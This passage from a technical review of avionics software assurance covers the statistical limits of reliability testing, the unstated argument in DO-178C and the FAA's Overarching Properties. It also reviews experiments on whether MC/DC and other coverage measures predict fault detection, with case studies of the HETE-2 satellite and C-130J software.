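That is about 340,000 years on one machine. If the program fails once during the test, the required test time rises to about 4.7 billion hours. A more realistic test, with ten machines running for a year without failure, would show only that the rate is below about one in 29,000 hours. Butler and Finelli doubted that a developer could often afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

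Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to use a reliability growth model, which tracks how the failure rate falls as developers fix faults and extrapolates from there. They fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes. But each remaining fault causes failures less often than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about another 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

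The other shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 90 million hours. Without independence, it could fail as often as once in 185 hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

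Good results from such an experiment would not prove that the versions fail independently either. If versions failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove the independence assumption but can never establish it at the level that aircraft need.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which considered the same methods along with arguments from good engineering practice. Even in combination, these often fell several orders of magnitude short of the dependability some applications required.

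Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still held this view, but noted that cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that judges its results are correct. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who attributed a fixed numerical limit to them, because what a test can show depends on the system.

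A reactor protection system that acts only on demand, for example, can be easier to test than flight controls that run continuously. By the same formula, about 30,000 failure-free demands would support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, the least strict figure in SIL 4's range. But requirements have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a protection system that failed no more than once in 10 million demands. For a later proposed reactor, the limit was one failure in a billion demands, which would take 3 billion failure-free demands to show.

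### What good practice is evidence of

DO-178C and IEC 61508 both rely mostly on prescribed work. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but says that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

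Littlewood and Strigini point out that reviews, proofs and tests provide a different kind of evidence. They are meant to leave no faults, so they bear on the probability that the software is perfect, which is not the same as a low failure rate. If the evidence justified 99 percent confidence that a program had no dangerous faults, the chance of a dangerous failure would be at most 1 percent, however long the fleet flew. A program known to fail on average once in a billion hours would have about a 10 percent chance of failing during 100 million hours of service.

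Nobody knows how to derive a figure like 99 percent from compliance documents. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the recommended practices for a given safety integrity level proves about the finished system.

Some engineers used the 1993 argument to defend the existing rules. If nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, they reasoned, then it was right to certify software under DO-178B without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this. They thought that an authority facing such a requirement should either refuse the system or openly accept a less demanding figure, which would be a political decision about risk. Their position is the stronger one, because the limit on testing explains why the standards need a substitute for measurement but is not evidence that the chosen substitute works.

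### The argument that DO-178C leaves unstated

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety. DO-178C does not contain one, so Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument it implies. They used the standard's own wording where they could and did not invent reasons missing from its text. The FAA's former chief scientific adviser on software reviewed their early drafts.

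The top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety for its software level. At Level D, this claim rests on two premises, that the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements and that the finished program satisfactorily refines the high-level requirements. A separate confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence for those premises.

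| Level | Main argument about the software | Confidence argument |
|---|---|---|
| D | High-level requirements comply with system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and are traceable. The program complies with them, copes with abnormal inputs and suits its computer. | Planning, requirements coverage, configuration management, quality assurance, liaison with the authority |
| C | Adds that high-level requirements are verifiable, follow the project's standards and use accurate algorithms | Adds low-level requirements, design, source code and statement coverage |
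| B | Adds six checks on verifiability and on compatibility with the computer | Adds decision coverage and many independent checks |
| A | Adds nothing | Adds MC/DC, the check on machine code that the compiler added, and more independent checks |

All the structural coverage measures, including MC/DC, are in the right-hand column. They provide reasons to believe that the tests were thorough, but don't directly describe how the software behaves. Developers of Level A software therefore make almost the same claims about it as Level B developers make about theirs, but must give the authority stronger grounds for believing them.

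Holloway and Graydon had the most trouble with the steps that connect premises to conclusions. At Level D, three checks are supposed to show that the high-level requirements refine the system requirements. Neither DO-178C nor its official supporting document explains why those three are enough, or why Level C needs three more, so they could only write that satisfying the objectives "is sufficient for Level D software". The committee behind DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less on the reasons, and even less on which objectives belonged at which level.

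They also found that no DO-178C objective directly requires a developer to show that the requirements are complete. In the reverser example, nobody had written down that the engine must be at idle, and no objective would require anyone to look for that omission.

### Correct code and a safe system

The top claim of the reconstructed argument is about safety, but its premises are about correctness. Set out in full, the reasoning needs three statements:

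1. If the requirements contain everything that safety needs, and the software meets them, then the software is acceptably safe.
2. The software meets its requirements.
3. The requirements contain everything that safety needs.

DO-178C's objectives support statement 2. Statement 3 depends on the separate safety process and on the engineers who write the system requirements. DO-178C supports it only by requiring that derived requirements be sent back to the safety engineers.

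The reverser example shows how much depends on statement 3. The requirement permits opening only when both main wheels report weight. An aircraft landing in a crosswind may touch down on one wheel first, and on a wet runway the other may be slow to register weight. The software would then keep the reverser closed, as required, when the pilots needed it to stop the aircraft. Requirements like this one have been a decisive factor in some real accidents.

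In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper on whether such standards work, Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that defects in requirements cause more trouble than defects in implementation. They add that safety can depend on design choices that no software test examines. For example, a designer might save money by putting a function into an unrelated unit with spare computing power. The software could be correct, but the crew might struggle to connect the unit's error messages with the symptoms they see.

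Even statement 2 gets only indirect support. Each of DO-178C's objectives concerns something an assessor can check, such as whether someone reviewed the requirements or whether the tests reached the specified coverage, and Graydon and Holloway observe that none of them measures correctness itself.

Holloway and Graydon think the division of labour is justified in aviation, where a separate safety process exists and engineers understand how much depends on it. They warn that DO-178C alone would work badly in fields where software developers write their own requirements. They also ask whether the two processes can stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

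### Prescribed objectives or explicit arguments

A developer starting a Level A project knows all 71 objectives in advance and can plan and price the work. An auditor can pick a requirement, follow its links to the code and the tests, and ask who checked them. An applicant who has not achieved MC/DC will find it hard to make up for that with a written argument. Graydon and Holloway report that participants in a 2014 workshop suggested that a standard may also keep out organisations that lack the skill to comply, and that it gives certifiers the power to insist on safer designs. Prescribed objectives also let people agree on what to do when they disagree about the reasons, as the DO-178C committee did.

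Graydon and Holloway found little compelling evidence that the standards themselves produce safe software. Aviation's good safety record could be due to the standards, but it could also be due to careful developers who would have built safe systems anyway. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would carry on much as before if the standards disappeared. Prescribed objectives are also not quite as predictable as they look. Applicants report that assessors differ in what they ask for, and Holloway and Graydon suspect this is partly because the standards don't explain why the objectives exist. An assessor who doesn't know an objective's purpose has to decide alone how much evidence is enough.

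Under the argument-based approach, the applicant writes an assurance case for the particular product, and reviewers can challenge any step in it. A reviewer of the reverser might question the assumption that both wheels always register weight promptly, and ask what happens in a crosswind. An argument can also cover techniques and hazards that the committee never considered. Some standards, such as ISO 26262, already require a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety.

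One objection to assurance cases is that applicants will choose the reasoning that suits them, and that fluent writing can hide a weak argument. Reviewing an assurance case also takes more judgement than checking a list, and two reviewers may reach different verdicts. Holloway and Graydon acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how to evaluate assurance cases, including whether an argument's strength can sensibly be quantified. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini observed that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are as improbable as the rules demand are often wrong.

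Supporters of assurance cases can reply that DO-178C also rests on an argument, which was hard to examine until someone wrote it out. That is a good reason for standards committees to publish their reasoning, but a weaker reason to let every applicant write a new argument, since a shared checklist at least saves reviewers from judging each product's logic from scratch.

### The Overarching Properties

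The FAA has sponsored an attempt to find a middle way. At a workshop in December 2015, engineers from industry and government set out to reduce the existing objectives for software, hardware and whole systems to a very small set. George Romanski, the former Verocel president, had by 2019 become the FAA's chief scientific and technical adviser for software and helped to keep the work going. The result was the three Overarching Properties, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out:

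- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders need. Those needs include the ones that the safety assessment and the regulations identify.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the record requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning that it does not compromise the safety assessment.

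DO-178C would require the team to remove the leftover maintenance-mode line in the reverser controller. Under Innocuity, the line could stay if the team showed that it was harmless. Coverage measurement would be one way to find such lines, but there would be no percentage that every project had to reach.

Intent goes further than DO-178C because it requires completeness, but it only narrows the gap in the safety argument. If the safety engineers realised that the engine must be at idle but the written record left this out, the product would lack Intent. If nobody had thought of it, the record could still match everything the stakeholders had asked for. The applicant may assume that the stakeholders know enough to express their needs, and the safety assessment remains a separate task. Holloway also says that nobody has yet conclusively demonstrated that the three properties are sufficient.

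After agreeing on the properties, the working group had trouble deciding how an applicant should show them. It spent most of 2017 and 2018 writing criteria for evaluators, some for judging the product directly and others for judging the developer's process. In 2018, case studies by the European research project RESSAC found deficiencies in both. The attempt to give the alternative a checklist of its own had failed, and the group turned to explicit arguments. Wasson and Holloway, who worked at the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation and at NASA, published the group's guide to writing these arguments, *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, in January 2022.

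Industry's response was mixed from the start. Patmos Engineering, a consultancy, recalls in *Overarching Properties* that the first public presentation in 2016 caused confusion and concern. People worried about training, consistent oversight, acceptance by other countries' authorities and whether the new approach would save any money. A later Electronic Design article, *Exploring Overarching Properties as a COTS Software Platform Vendor*, identified Intent as a particular difficulty because a company that sells an operating system for many aircraft has no single set of aircraft needs against which to check its specification. According to the article, suppliers could also expect to have to persuade customers and regulators to accept the change.

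By 2025 supporters were still responding to the criticism that the properties were too abstract to use. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, lists 14 case studies, including an auxiliary power unit controller, several code-generation tools and a neural network that monitors an aircraft battery. The battery monitor's developers could establish Innocuity but could not fully show Intent or Correctness, because they could not be sure that their data were representative. Daw and Holloway reasonably take this as a sign that the method exposes weaknesses. Their broader claim that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully needs some caution, because they describe the studies as explorations of how applicants might show compliance. At least one study applied the properties retrospectively to an existing system, and an argument that its own authors accept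 has not yet been tested by a certification authority.

Their paper also states that it does not represent the FAA's official views. As of late 2026, an applicant whose product fits DO-178C badly can still propose an argument based on the Overarching Properties, because the FAA accepts other means of compliance. Assurance cases have attracted interest for AI systems for much the same reason. The applicant would have to persuade the authority that the argument was good enough, without agreed criteria for judging it.

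## Controlled experiments on coverage and fault detection

DO-178C implicitly treats high structural coverage as a reason to trust the tests. Researchers can test this assumption experimentally. They usually take a working program and make many faulty copies of it, typically by seeding one small fault in each, such as changing `<` to `<=`. They then assemble many test sets, measure the coverage each set reaches, run each set on the faulty copies, and count how many of the faults make at least one of its tests fail.

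Test set size complicates the comparison. Suppose one set has 10 tests and covers 30 percent of the program's statements, and another has 1,000 tests and covers 80 percent. The larger set will almost certainly find more faults, but coverage may not be the reason, because each extra test tends to raise coverage and is also another chance to find a fault. Chilenski's calculated detection rates for MC/DC had the same weakness, since they depended only on the number of tests.

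Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, summarised twelve earlier studies. Eight had found that at least one kind of coverage was related to fault detection independently of test suite size, but they differed on how strong the relation was, and some found it only at very high coverage. Most of the programs were tiny. In some studies the largest program had 78 lines, and until shortly before 2014 no study had used one with more than 5,905.

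### Random test sets from five Java programs

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, including a compiler, a database and a charting library. Each came with between 628 and 7,947 tests written by its developers. From these they randomly drew 1,000 subsets of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, up to 3,000 tests), for a total of 31,000. They used a tool to seed between 9,552 and 50,302 faults in each program.

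The researchers measured the relation between coverage and fault detection with Kendall's tau. A pair of test sets for the same program agrees if the set with higher coverage also finds more faults. Tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a tau of 0.8 means that 90 percent of pairs agree, and a tau of zero means that coverage predicts fault detection no better than chance.

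Ignoring the size of the test sets, tau between coverage and the share of seeded faults found was between 0.79 and 0.95. Among sets of equal size, tau was always lower, but the size of the drop varied widely. For Joda Time, a date-and-time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the sets. A second score counted only the seeded faults in code that the set had run. Among sets of equal size, coverage was generally only weakly related to this score. The second score leaves out the most obvious benefit of coverage, though, because tests cannot find a fault in code they never run.

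The kind of coverage made little difference, since statement coverage, decision coverage and a stricter measure ranked the test sets in almost the same order. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested code but works poorly as a quality target. They added that aviation's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily improving quality.

That last conclusion goes well beyond their data. Their strictest measure required every combination of conditions, which MC/DC does not. More importantly, their test sets were far below the coverage that certified projects reach. Even the developers' complete sets covered only 27 to 91 percent of statements, and 9 to 70 percent on the strictest measure, and the random subsets could not cover more. If coverage starts to matter only near 100 percent, as some earlier studies suggested, this experiment would have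 missed it. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledged this possibility, but thought that a relation appearing only at 90 percent would have no practical use for most developers. Level A teams do work in that range, because they have to account for every part of the code.

They also treated every seeded fault that the complete test set missed as a harmless change that no test could detect. For Apache POI, this was 35 percent of the seeded faults. Some of these were probably real faults that the developers' tests were too weak to find.

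### The dispute over holding size fixed

At the same conference in 2014, Rahul Gopinath and colleagues reported almost the opposite result. They compared about 250 Java projects, each with its own test set, and found that statement coverage was quite a good predictor of the share of seeded faults the tests detected. Adding test set size to their model did not improve the prediction.

Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and five colleagues (2020) later tried to explain the contradiction in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*. They argued that researchers should not hold test-suite size fixed at all. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a bug, and those goals determine how many tests they write. Size may therefore be part of how coverage works instead of a rival explanation. If a developer aiming for higher coverage writes more tests,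 and those tests find more faults, then an experiment that fixes the number of tests removes the effect it was meant to measure. The number of tests is also a poor measure of effort, since one test may check a single value and another a whole transaction.

Their statistical objection concerns experiments that look at one real fault at a time, where a test set either finds the fault or doesn't. If a pool has N tests, of which K expose the fault, then n tests drawn at random will find it with probability

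p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For one real fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of 6,068 tests exposed it. A random tenth of the pool misses any one of those tests 90 percent of the time and misses all 23 about 9 percent of the time, so it finds the fault with 91 percent probability. If nine sets in ten succeed, there is little variation left for coverage or any other score to explain. Chen and colleagues calculated that even a perfect relation would then give an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of only 0.56. Researchers who read such figures by the usual rules of thumb will call a strong relation a weak one.

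This objection most weakens a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, because it used single real faults. It applies less directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured what share of thousands of faults the tests found. But the argument about how developers write tests applies to their study too, and it is a good reason not to read their low correlations as proof that pursuing coverage is useless.

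Chen and colleagues then ran their own experiment on 231 real faults from Java programs. For each fault, they took the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it raised coverage, stopping when no test could raise it further. They did this 100 times per fault and compared each set with a random one of the same size. On average, the sets chosen for coverage were more likely to find the fault. Choosing tests by the seeded faults they detected was no better than choosing by coverage until coverage could rise no further, but it could keep improving the set after that. The best method at every size was to choose by coverage first, then by seeded faults.

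Developers had found and fixed all 231 faults, and the test pool for each fault contained at least one test that exposed it. The experiment therefore shows that coverage is a sensible way to choose among good existing tests, but not whether coverage would have led anyone to write a fault-exposing test that was missing.

### Tests generated to reach MC/DC

Mats Heimdahl's group at the University of Minnesota studied a situation closer to certification, in which a tool writes the tests and MC/DC is the goal. Heimdahl, George and Weber (2004), in *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?*, generated tests with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach and either proves a claim about them or returns a counterexample. They asked it to prove that an item of coverage was impossible, and the counterexample was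 a test that achieved it. These tests found fewer faults than random ones.

Staats, Gay, Whalen and Heimdahl got a similar result in 2012 on four production avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, although a NASA example behaved differently. Gay, Staats and colleagues extended this work to seven systems in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*. Two of the Rockwell Collins systems are parts of a cockpit display manager, and two decide the vertical and lateral modes of a flight guidance system. The NASA example models a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and the last two systems are parts of a medical infusion pump.

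The researchers seeded 250 faults in each system and used a model checker to generate tests for several coverage measures. They also generated 1,000 random tests per system, each 2 to 10 steps long, where a step means reading the inputs once and producing outputs. For each measure they made 50 compact test sets by dropping tests that added no coverage. They compared each set with a set of random tests with the same total number of steps, so that size could not explain a difference in fault detection.

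The table gives the median percentage of seeded faults that the tests found when they checked only the program's outputs. The figures in brackets are for random test sets of the same size. Observable MC/DC, in the last column, is stricter because it also requires a condition's effect to reach something the test checks.

| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random tests, filtered to keep MC/DC | Generated for observable MC/DC |
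|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager, part 1 | 18.6 (36.0) | 34.7 (34.3) | 90.5 (83.5) |
| Display manager, part 2 | 79.8 (86.0) | 90.9 (88.1) | 95.7 (88.9) |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 (78.2) | 81.9 (76.6) | 97.5 (77.4) |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 (93.4) | 89.7 (87.7) | 95.3 (90.1) |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 (2.0) | 2.0 (2.0) | 26.9 (2.0) |
| Infusion management | 31.6 (11.3) | 6.9 (7.3) | 43.3 (12.1) |
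| Infusion alarms | 40.5 (14.6) | 15.0 (14.6) | 58.3 (15.4) |

Tests generated to reach MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests of the same size on all four avionics systems. In the first display system, the generated tests reached 100 percent MC/DC but found fewer than one in five faults.

The main cause was masking. The generated tests were only a step or two long and changed a few inputs, leaving the others at false or zero. They ran the faulty code and produced a wrong internal value, but that value did not reach an output. When Gay and colleagues compared every internal variable with its correct value, the same kind of test found 88.6 percent of the faults in the first display system instead of 18.6 percent. Few projects could check that way, because someone would have to work out the correct value of every variable at every step. The random tests were longer and varied all the inputs,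 so more of the errors reached the outputs.

Random testing did badly on the other three systems because much of their behaviour appears only after particular sequences of inputs. The random tests for shuttle docking reached less than half of the achievable MC/DC and found 2 percent of the faults. The model checker generated the necessary sequences, but its tests found fewer than half the faults in each of these systems.

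### Observable MC/DC and program structure

Whalen, Gay and colleagues proposed observable MC/DC in 2013 in response to the masking problem. A shortened version of an example from Gay and colleagues shows how it works:

`t := A and (D or not C)`
`output := t or C`

MC/DC requires a tester to show that `D` can change `t`, which is possible only when `A` and `C` are true. But when `C` is true, the output is true whatever `t` is, so the two tests that show the effect of `D` have identical outputs. They still count towards MC/DC but not towards Observable MC/DC, and no other pair of tests for this fragment would qualify.

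One drawback of the stricter measure, observable MC/DC, is that it can include obligations no test can meet. The generated tests reached between 90 and nearly 100 percent observable MC/DC on the four avionics systems, but only 51 to 76 percent on the other three. They still found more seeded faults than random test suites of the same size on all seven systems.

Here too, part of the improvement comes from larger test sets. In the first display system, detection rose from 18.6 percent with MC/DC to 90.5 percent with observable MC/DC. Detection by random sets of matching size rose from 36.0 to 83.5 percent, which means that the observable MC/DC sets were much larger. The observable MC/DC sets detected 7 percentage points more than random sets of the same size.

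Observable MC/DC also depends less on program structure. Heimdahl's group had found in earlier experiments that rewriting a program without changing its logic could significantly change the number of tests needed for MC/DC, as happened with the split expression in the worked example. Observable MC/DC requires tests to carry each condition's effect through to an output, so breaking a decision into smaller statements reduces the number of tests needed by much less.

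The experiments also suggest caution about minimizing test sets. Heimdahl and Devaraj found in 2004 that reducing a test set while preserving its MC/DC significantly reduced the number of faults it found. Chen and colleagues saw a substantial loss in fault detection when they reduced test sets to the minimum that kept coverage. Tool developers still treat the smallest set as the ideal. The optional ranking in Lee and Nam's tool accounts for the cost of preparing, checking and running each minimal set, but not the faults it finds.

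### Coverage as a target and coverage as a check

Gay and colleagues used coverage in two ways, and the difference matters for judging DO-178C. For the results in the first column of the table, a tool wrote each test to reach some item of coverage. For those in the middle column, a random generator produced the tests, and the researchers used coverage only to decide which to keep and when they had enough. On the avionics systems, tests selected this way found slightly more faults than random sets of the same size, by up to about 5 percentage points, though the difference on the first display system could have been due to chance. Selecting tests this way made almost no difference on the other three systems, where the random tests never got close to full coverage.

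A test-generation tool directed at a line usually takes the shortest route to it and stops there. The coverage report then shows that the line ran, but is weak evidence that the function was tested thoroughly. If the tests were not generated to achieve coverage, full coverage at least suggests that they were varied enough to reach all of the code. For this reason, Chilenski and Miller recommended MC/DC as a supplement, and DO-178C likewise uses it to analyze tests that engineers have already written from the requirements.

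None of these experiments reproduces that arrangement. Inozemtseva and Holmes used coverage to score random subsets of existing tests. Chen and colleagues used it to choose among existing tests. Gay and colleagues checked random tests, which are not based on requirements. A direct experiment would have engineers write tests from requirements, measure the faults found, close the coverage gaps by going back to the requirements, and measure again. Gay and colleagues cite only one study that used MC/DC to complement functional testing, in which Dupuy and Leveson found that it improved the tests. Experiments with seeded faults would also miss some of the benefit of checking coverage, because a gap can lead a team to an unwritten requirement or dead code without increasing the number of faults detected.

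Developers under pressure may go back to treating coverage as a target instead of a check. Gay and colleagues thought it inevitable that some would use test generators to cut the cost of reaching the required coverage. *Automated Unit Test Case Generation* (Wang, Suleiman and Alibasa, 2025) summarises a 2022 review by Kurmaku and colleagues that compared generated tests with tests written by people. Most of the studies in that review reported no significant difference overall, but generated tests could reach higher coverage, while tests written by people might find more faults.

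The experiments in this section did not include tests written by language models. A developer who asks a language model to raise a coverage figure is using coverage as a target, and if the model takes its expected results from the code, the tests will confirm whatever the code does. The results for model checkers may not apply to these tests, because a language model has no particular tendency to write the shortest possible test and can read the requirements if the developer supplies them. An experiment on such tests would have to report the faults found as well as the coverage reached, and compare the tests with other sets that take about as much effort to write and run.

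### Errors in the coverage figures

The tools that measure coverage can be wrong. Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) surveyed the market for the FAA in *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* and found 31 commercial products that measured some form of structural coverage. They wrote a prototype test suite for such tools and tried it on three of them, all of which produced anomalies.

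Part of the problem was that the industry did not agree on the definitions. Santhanam and colleagues list ten points that tool makers could interpret differently. One is whether branch coverage is the same as decision coverage. The reverser's `permit := left_weight and right_weight and (altitude < 10)` is a decision, but the program doesn't branch there, so a tool that counts only branches would have nothing to measure. Another is how to treat languages that stop evaluating an `and` as soon as one part is false. The remaining conditions are not evaluated in that test, so a tool needs a rule for whether the test counts for them.

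Under DO-178B, a team that relied on a tool's output without checking it had to qualify the tool by showing that it gave at least as much confidence as the work it replaced. A coverage tool cannot introduce a fault into the software, but it can miss a gap in the testing. Santhanam and colleagues worried that a team might misread a coverage objective and then qualify a tool that contained the same mistake.

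The study covered three unnamed products from nearly two decades ago, and the prototype contained only some of the planned tests. The results are good evidence that a vendor's claim to measure MC/DC needs checking, but they do not show how many certified projects have reported more coverage than they had, or how well current tools perform.

### What seeded faults and small programs cannot show

Researchers can seed hundreds or thousands of known faults in a program, more than any real project can supply. There is some evidence that seeded faults are a fair substitute for real ones. Andrews and colleagues found that both led to similar conclusions about how effective tests were, and Gay and colleagues relied on that finding for most of their work. But seeded faults are small mistakes in existing code, such as a wrong operator or variable, and many real faults are different.

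Gay and colleagues could compare seeded and real faults on the infusion pump because they had an early version of its software with ten known faults. Most were omissions or unclear requirements. For example, the pump could begin an infusion with an empty drug reservoir, and it could not handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel. In the infusion management software, MC/DC-generated tests had found almost three times as many seeded faults as random tests. On the version with real faults, only 1.8 percent of the MC/DC-generated tests failed, against 27.3 percent of the random tests. Observable MC/DC did better on that version, with 40.4 percent of its tests failing against 30.3 percent of random tests.

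These percentages are weaker evidence than the seeded-fault results. All the real faults of each subsystem were in one program, so the researchers could count failing tests but could not tell which fault caused each failure. In the alarm software, more than 90 percent of the random tests failed, mostly because of a single fault that made the program miss any alarm raised in its first step. A method can therefore score well by repeatedly finding one easy fault. Still, the results fit the objection that coverage cannot reveal missing code.

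The choice of programs also limits these experiments. The large Java systems were not built to a safety standard. The avionics systems are real modules of larger products, but the researchers tested each in isolation with tests of at most ten steps, so faults that depend on timing, hardware or data exchange between modules had little chance to appear.

Most of these experiments treated the original program's behavior as correct, so a test found a seeded fault if the faulty copy behaved differently. In a certified project, the expected result comes from a requirement, which may be wrong or which the test's author may misread. Comparing a program with its own altered copy cannot reveal either mistake.

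Finally, researchers mostly ask which of two test sets finds more faults, whereas a certification authority has to decide whether one set is enough. In the table, the vertical flight guidance tests generated to target observable MC/DC found 97.5 percent of the 250 seeded faults and missed about six. Whether those six would matter depends on what each could do to the aircraft and how often the conditions that trigger it occur in flight, and the experiments measured neither.

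## What individual projects found

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, tested real spacecraft software in the order that DO-178 prescribes, writing tests from the specification and then using coverage to check them. The experiments with seeded faults did not use coverage this way. Companies seldom publish these details of their testing, so the public evidence from real projects is limited to a few cases, and it matters who reported each one and how finished the software was at the time.

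### The HETE-2 satellite

HETE-2 was a small satellite that MIT built for NASA to study gamma-ray bursts. Its attitude control software, about 6,000 lines of C, kept the spacecraft pointing in the right direction, and a software failure could have ended the mission. The software had ten modes. Modes 0 to 6 took the satellite from tumbling after release to a steady position with its solar paddles deployed. Modes 7 and 8 alternated with orbital day and night, and mode 9 was a backup for commands from the ground.

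Dupuy and Leveson ran the software against a simulator that supplied sun directions, magnetic fields and small disturbances and moved the simulated satellite in response to the software's commands. For each mode, they checked that the software entered and left it at the right time, that its readings matched the satellite's state, and that the mode did its job. These functional tests found many errors. One threshold was a thousand times too large because someone had typed 1.7453 instead of 1.7453e-3. In mode 3, the software applied a required delay when one reading triggered the switch to another mode, but not when a different reading did.

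Dupuy and Leveson measured coverage with three tools. Most of the code that the tests had not run handled errors. No test had simulated a fault on the data link between the sensors and the computer, so the code for handling bad sensor data was untested. The tests also missed the code for handling a clock that jumps backwards, an implausible supply voltage, a mode number outside 0 to 9 and a switch to the backup magnetometer. One function, which limited the strength of the magnetic coils, never ran because another part of the program already did the same job. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that the software did not need it.

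The most instructive gap concerned the solar paddles. An early version of the program recorded them as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. The developers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so that "all deployed" became 15, but several places in the code still checked whether the value was 1. With all four paddles out, the program therefore used the satellite's inertia figures for stowed paddles. These were so close to the correct figures that nothing looked wrong in the simulator, but the coverage tool showed that the branch for deployed paddles had never run.

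A related error blocked a direct switch from mode 2 to mode 8. The specification did not mention this switch, so no functional test had included it.

Most of the tests added to close the coverage gaps passed, but some found new errors. When one sun sensor reported a fault, the software discarded the data from all of them. That was reasonable for a brief interruption, but if a sensor had failed permanently, the satellite would have ignored the healthy ones too. Another test fed in a bad magnetometer reading and crashed the program, because the error-handling code used an uninitialized pointer.

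On HETE-2, every additional test related to an important feature of the software, although some people in the aviation industry had complained that MC/DC makes testers flip variables just to reach a coverage figure. This is good evidence for checking requirements-based tests against the structure of the code, but much weaker evidence for choosing MC/DC over less demanding measures. Dupuy and Leveson describe one problem that only MC/DC exposed, by requiring a test of the second condition in an expression, but they say it would have caused no damage. Decision coverage would also have caught the paddle error. They attribute this to luck, because the expression contained an `or`, and decision coverage could have missed the error if it had contained an `and`. Their argument is fair, but it concerns a hypothetical error.

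Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson thought the share would have been higher if this program's specification for switching modes had not matched the structure of the code so closely. Because of that match, the functional tests had already covered much of the code. MC/DC was not much harder to reach than decision coverage, because only 11 percent of the decisions had more than one condition. The programmers had kept decisions simple by nesting one `if` inside another, but confusion in that kind of nesting led to the mode 3 error.

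Dupuy and Leveson ran their tests on a Unix workstation instead of the satellite's own processor, so the tests would not have satisfied DO-178B and could not reveal errors introduced by the compiler. They give examples of the errors found at each stage but no totals. Their functional tests included no failures on the sensor link, although DO-178 requires robustness tests with abnormal inputs. A certified project that took this requirement seriously would probably have found some of the same errors before measuring coverage.

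### The C-130J transport aircraft

A comparison from military aviation seems to contradict the HETE-2 result. In the US defence software journal CrossTalk (2003), Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ summarised the results of static analysis, in which engineers examine code without running it, on avionics such as flight controls, engine controls and anti-skid brakes. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines. He reported "no significant difference in anomaly rates" between code at Levels A and B. Level A requires MC/DC and Level B does not, so readers could easily conclude that MC/DC had no benefit.

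German gave anomaly rates by programming language. These are the figures for four of the six languages, in anomalies per thousand lines of code:

| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (automatically generated code) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (automatically generated code) |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for proof | | 4 | |

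About 1 percent of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share held for average Ada code, there would be one safety-related anomaly in every 4,000 lines. German did not publish separate rates for Levels A and B, the number of programs at each level, or the test he based the word "significant" on. He also reported "surprising amounts of dead code" at both levels and concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds.

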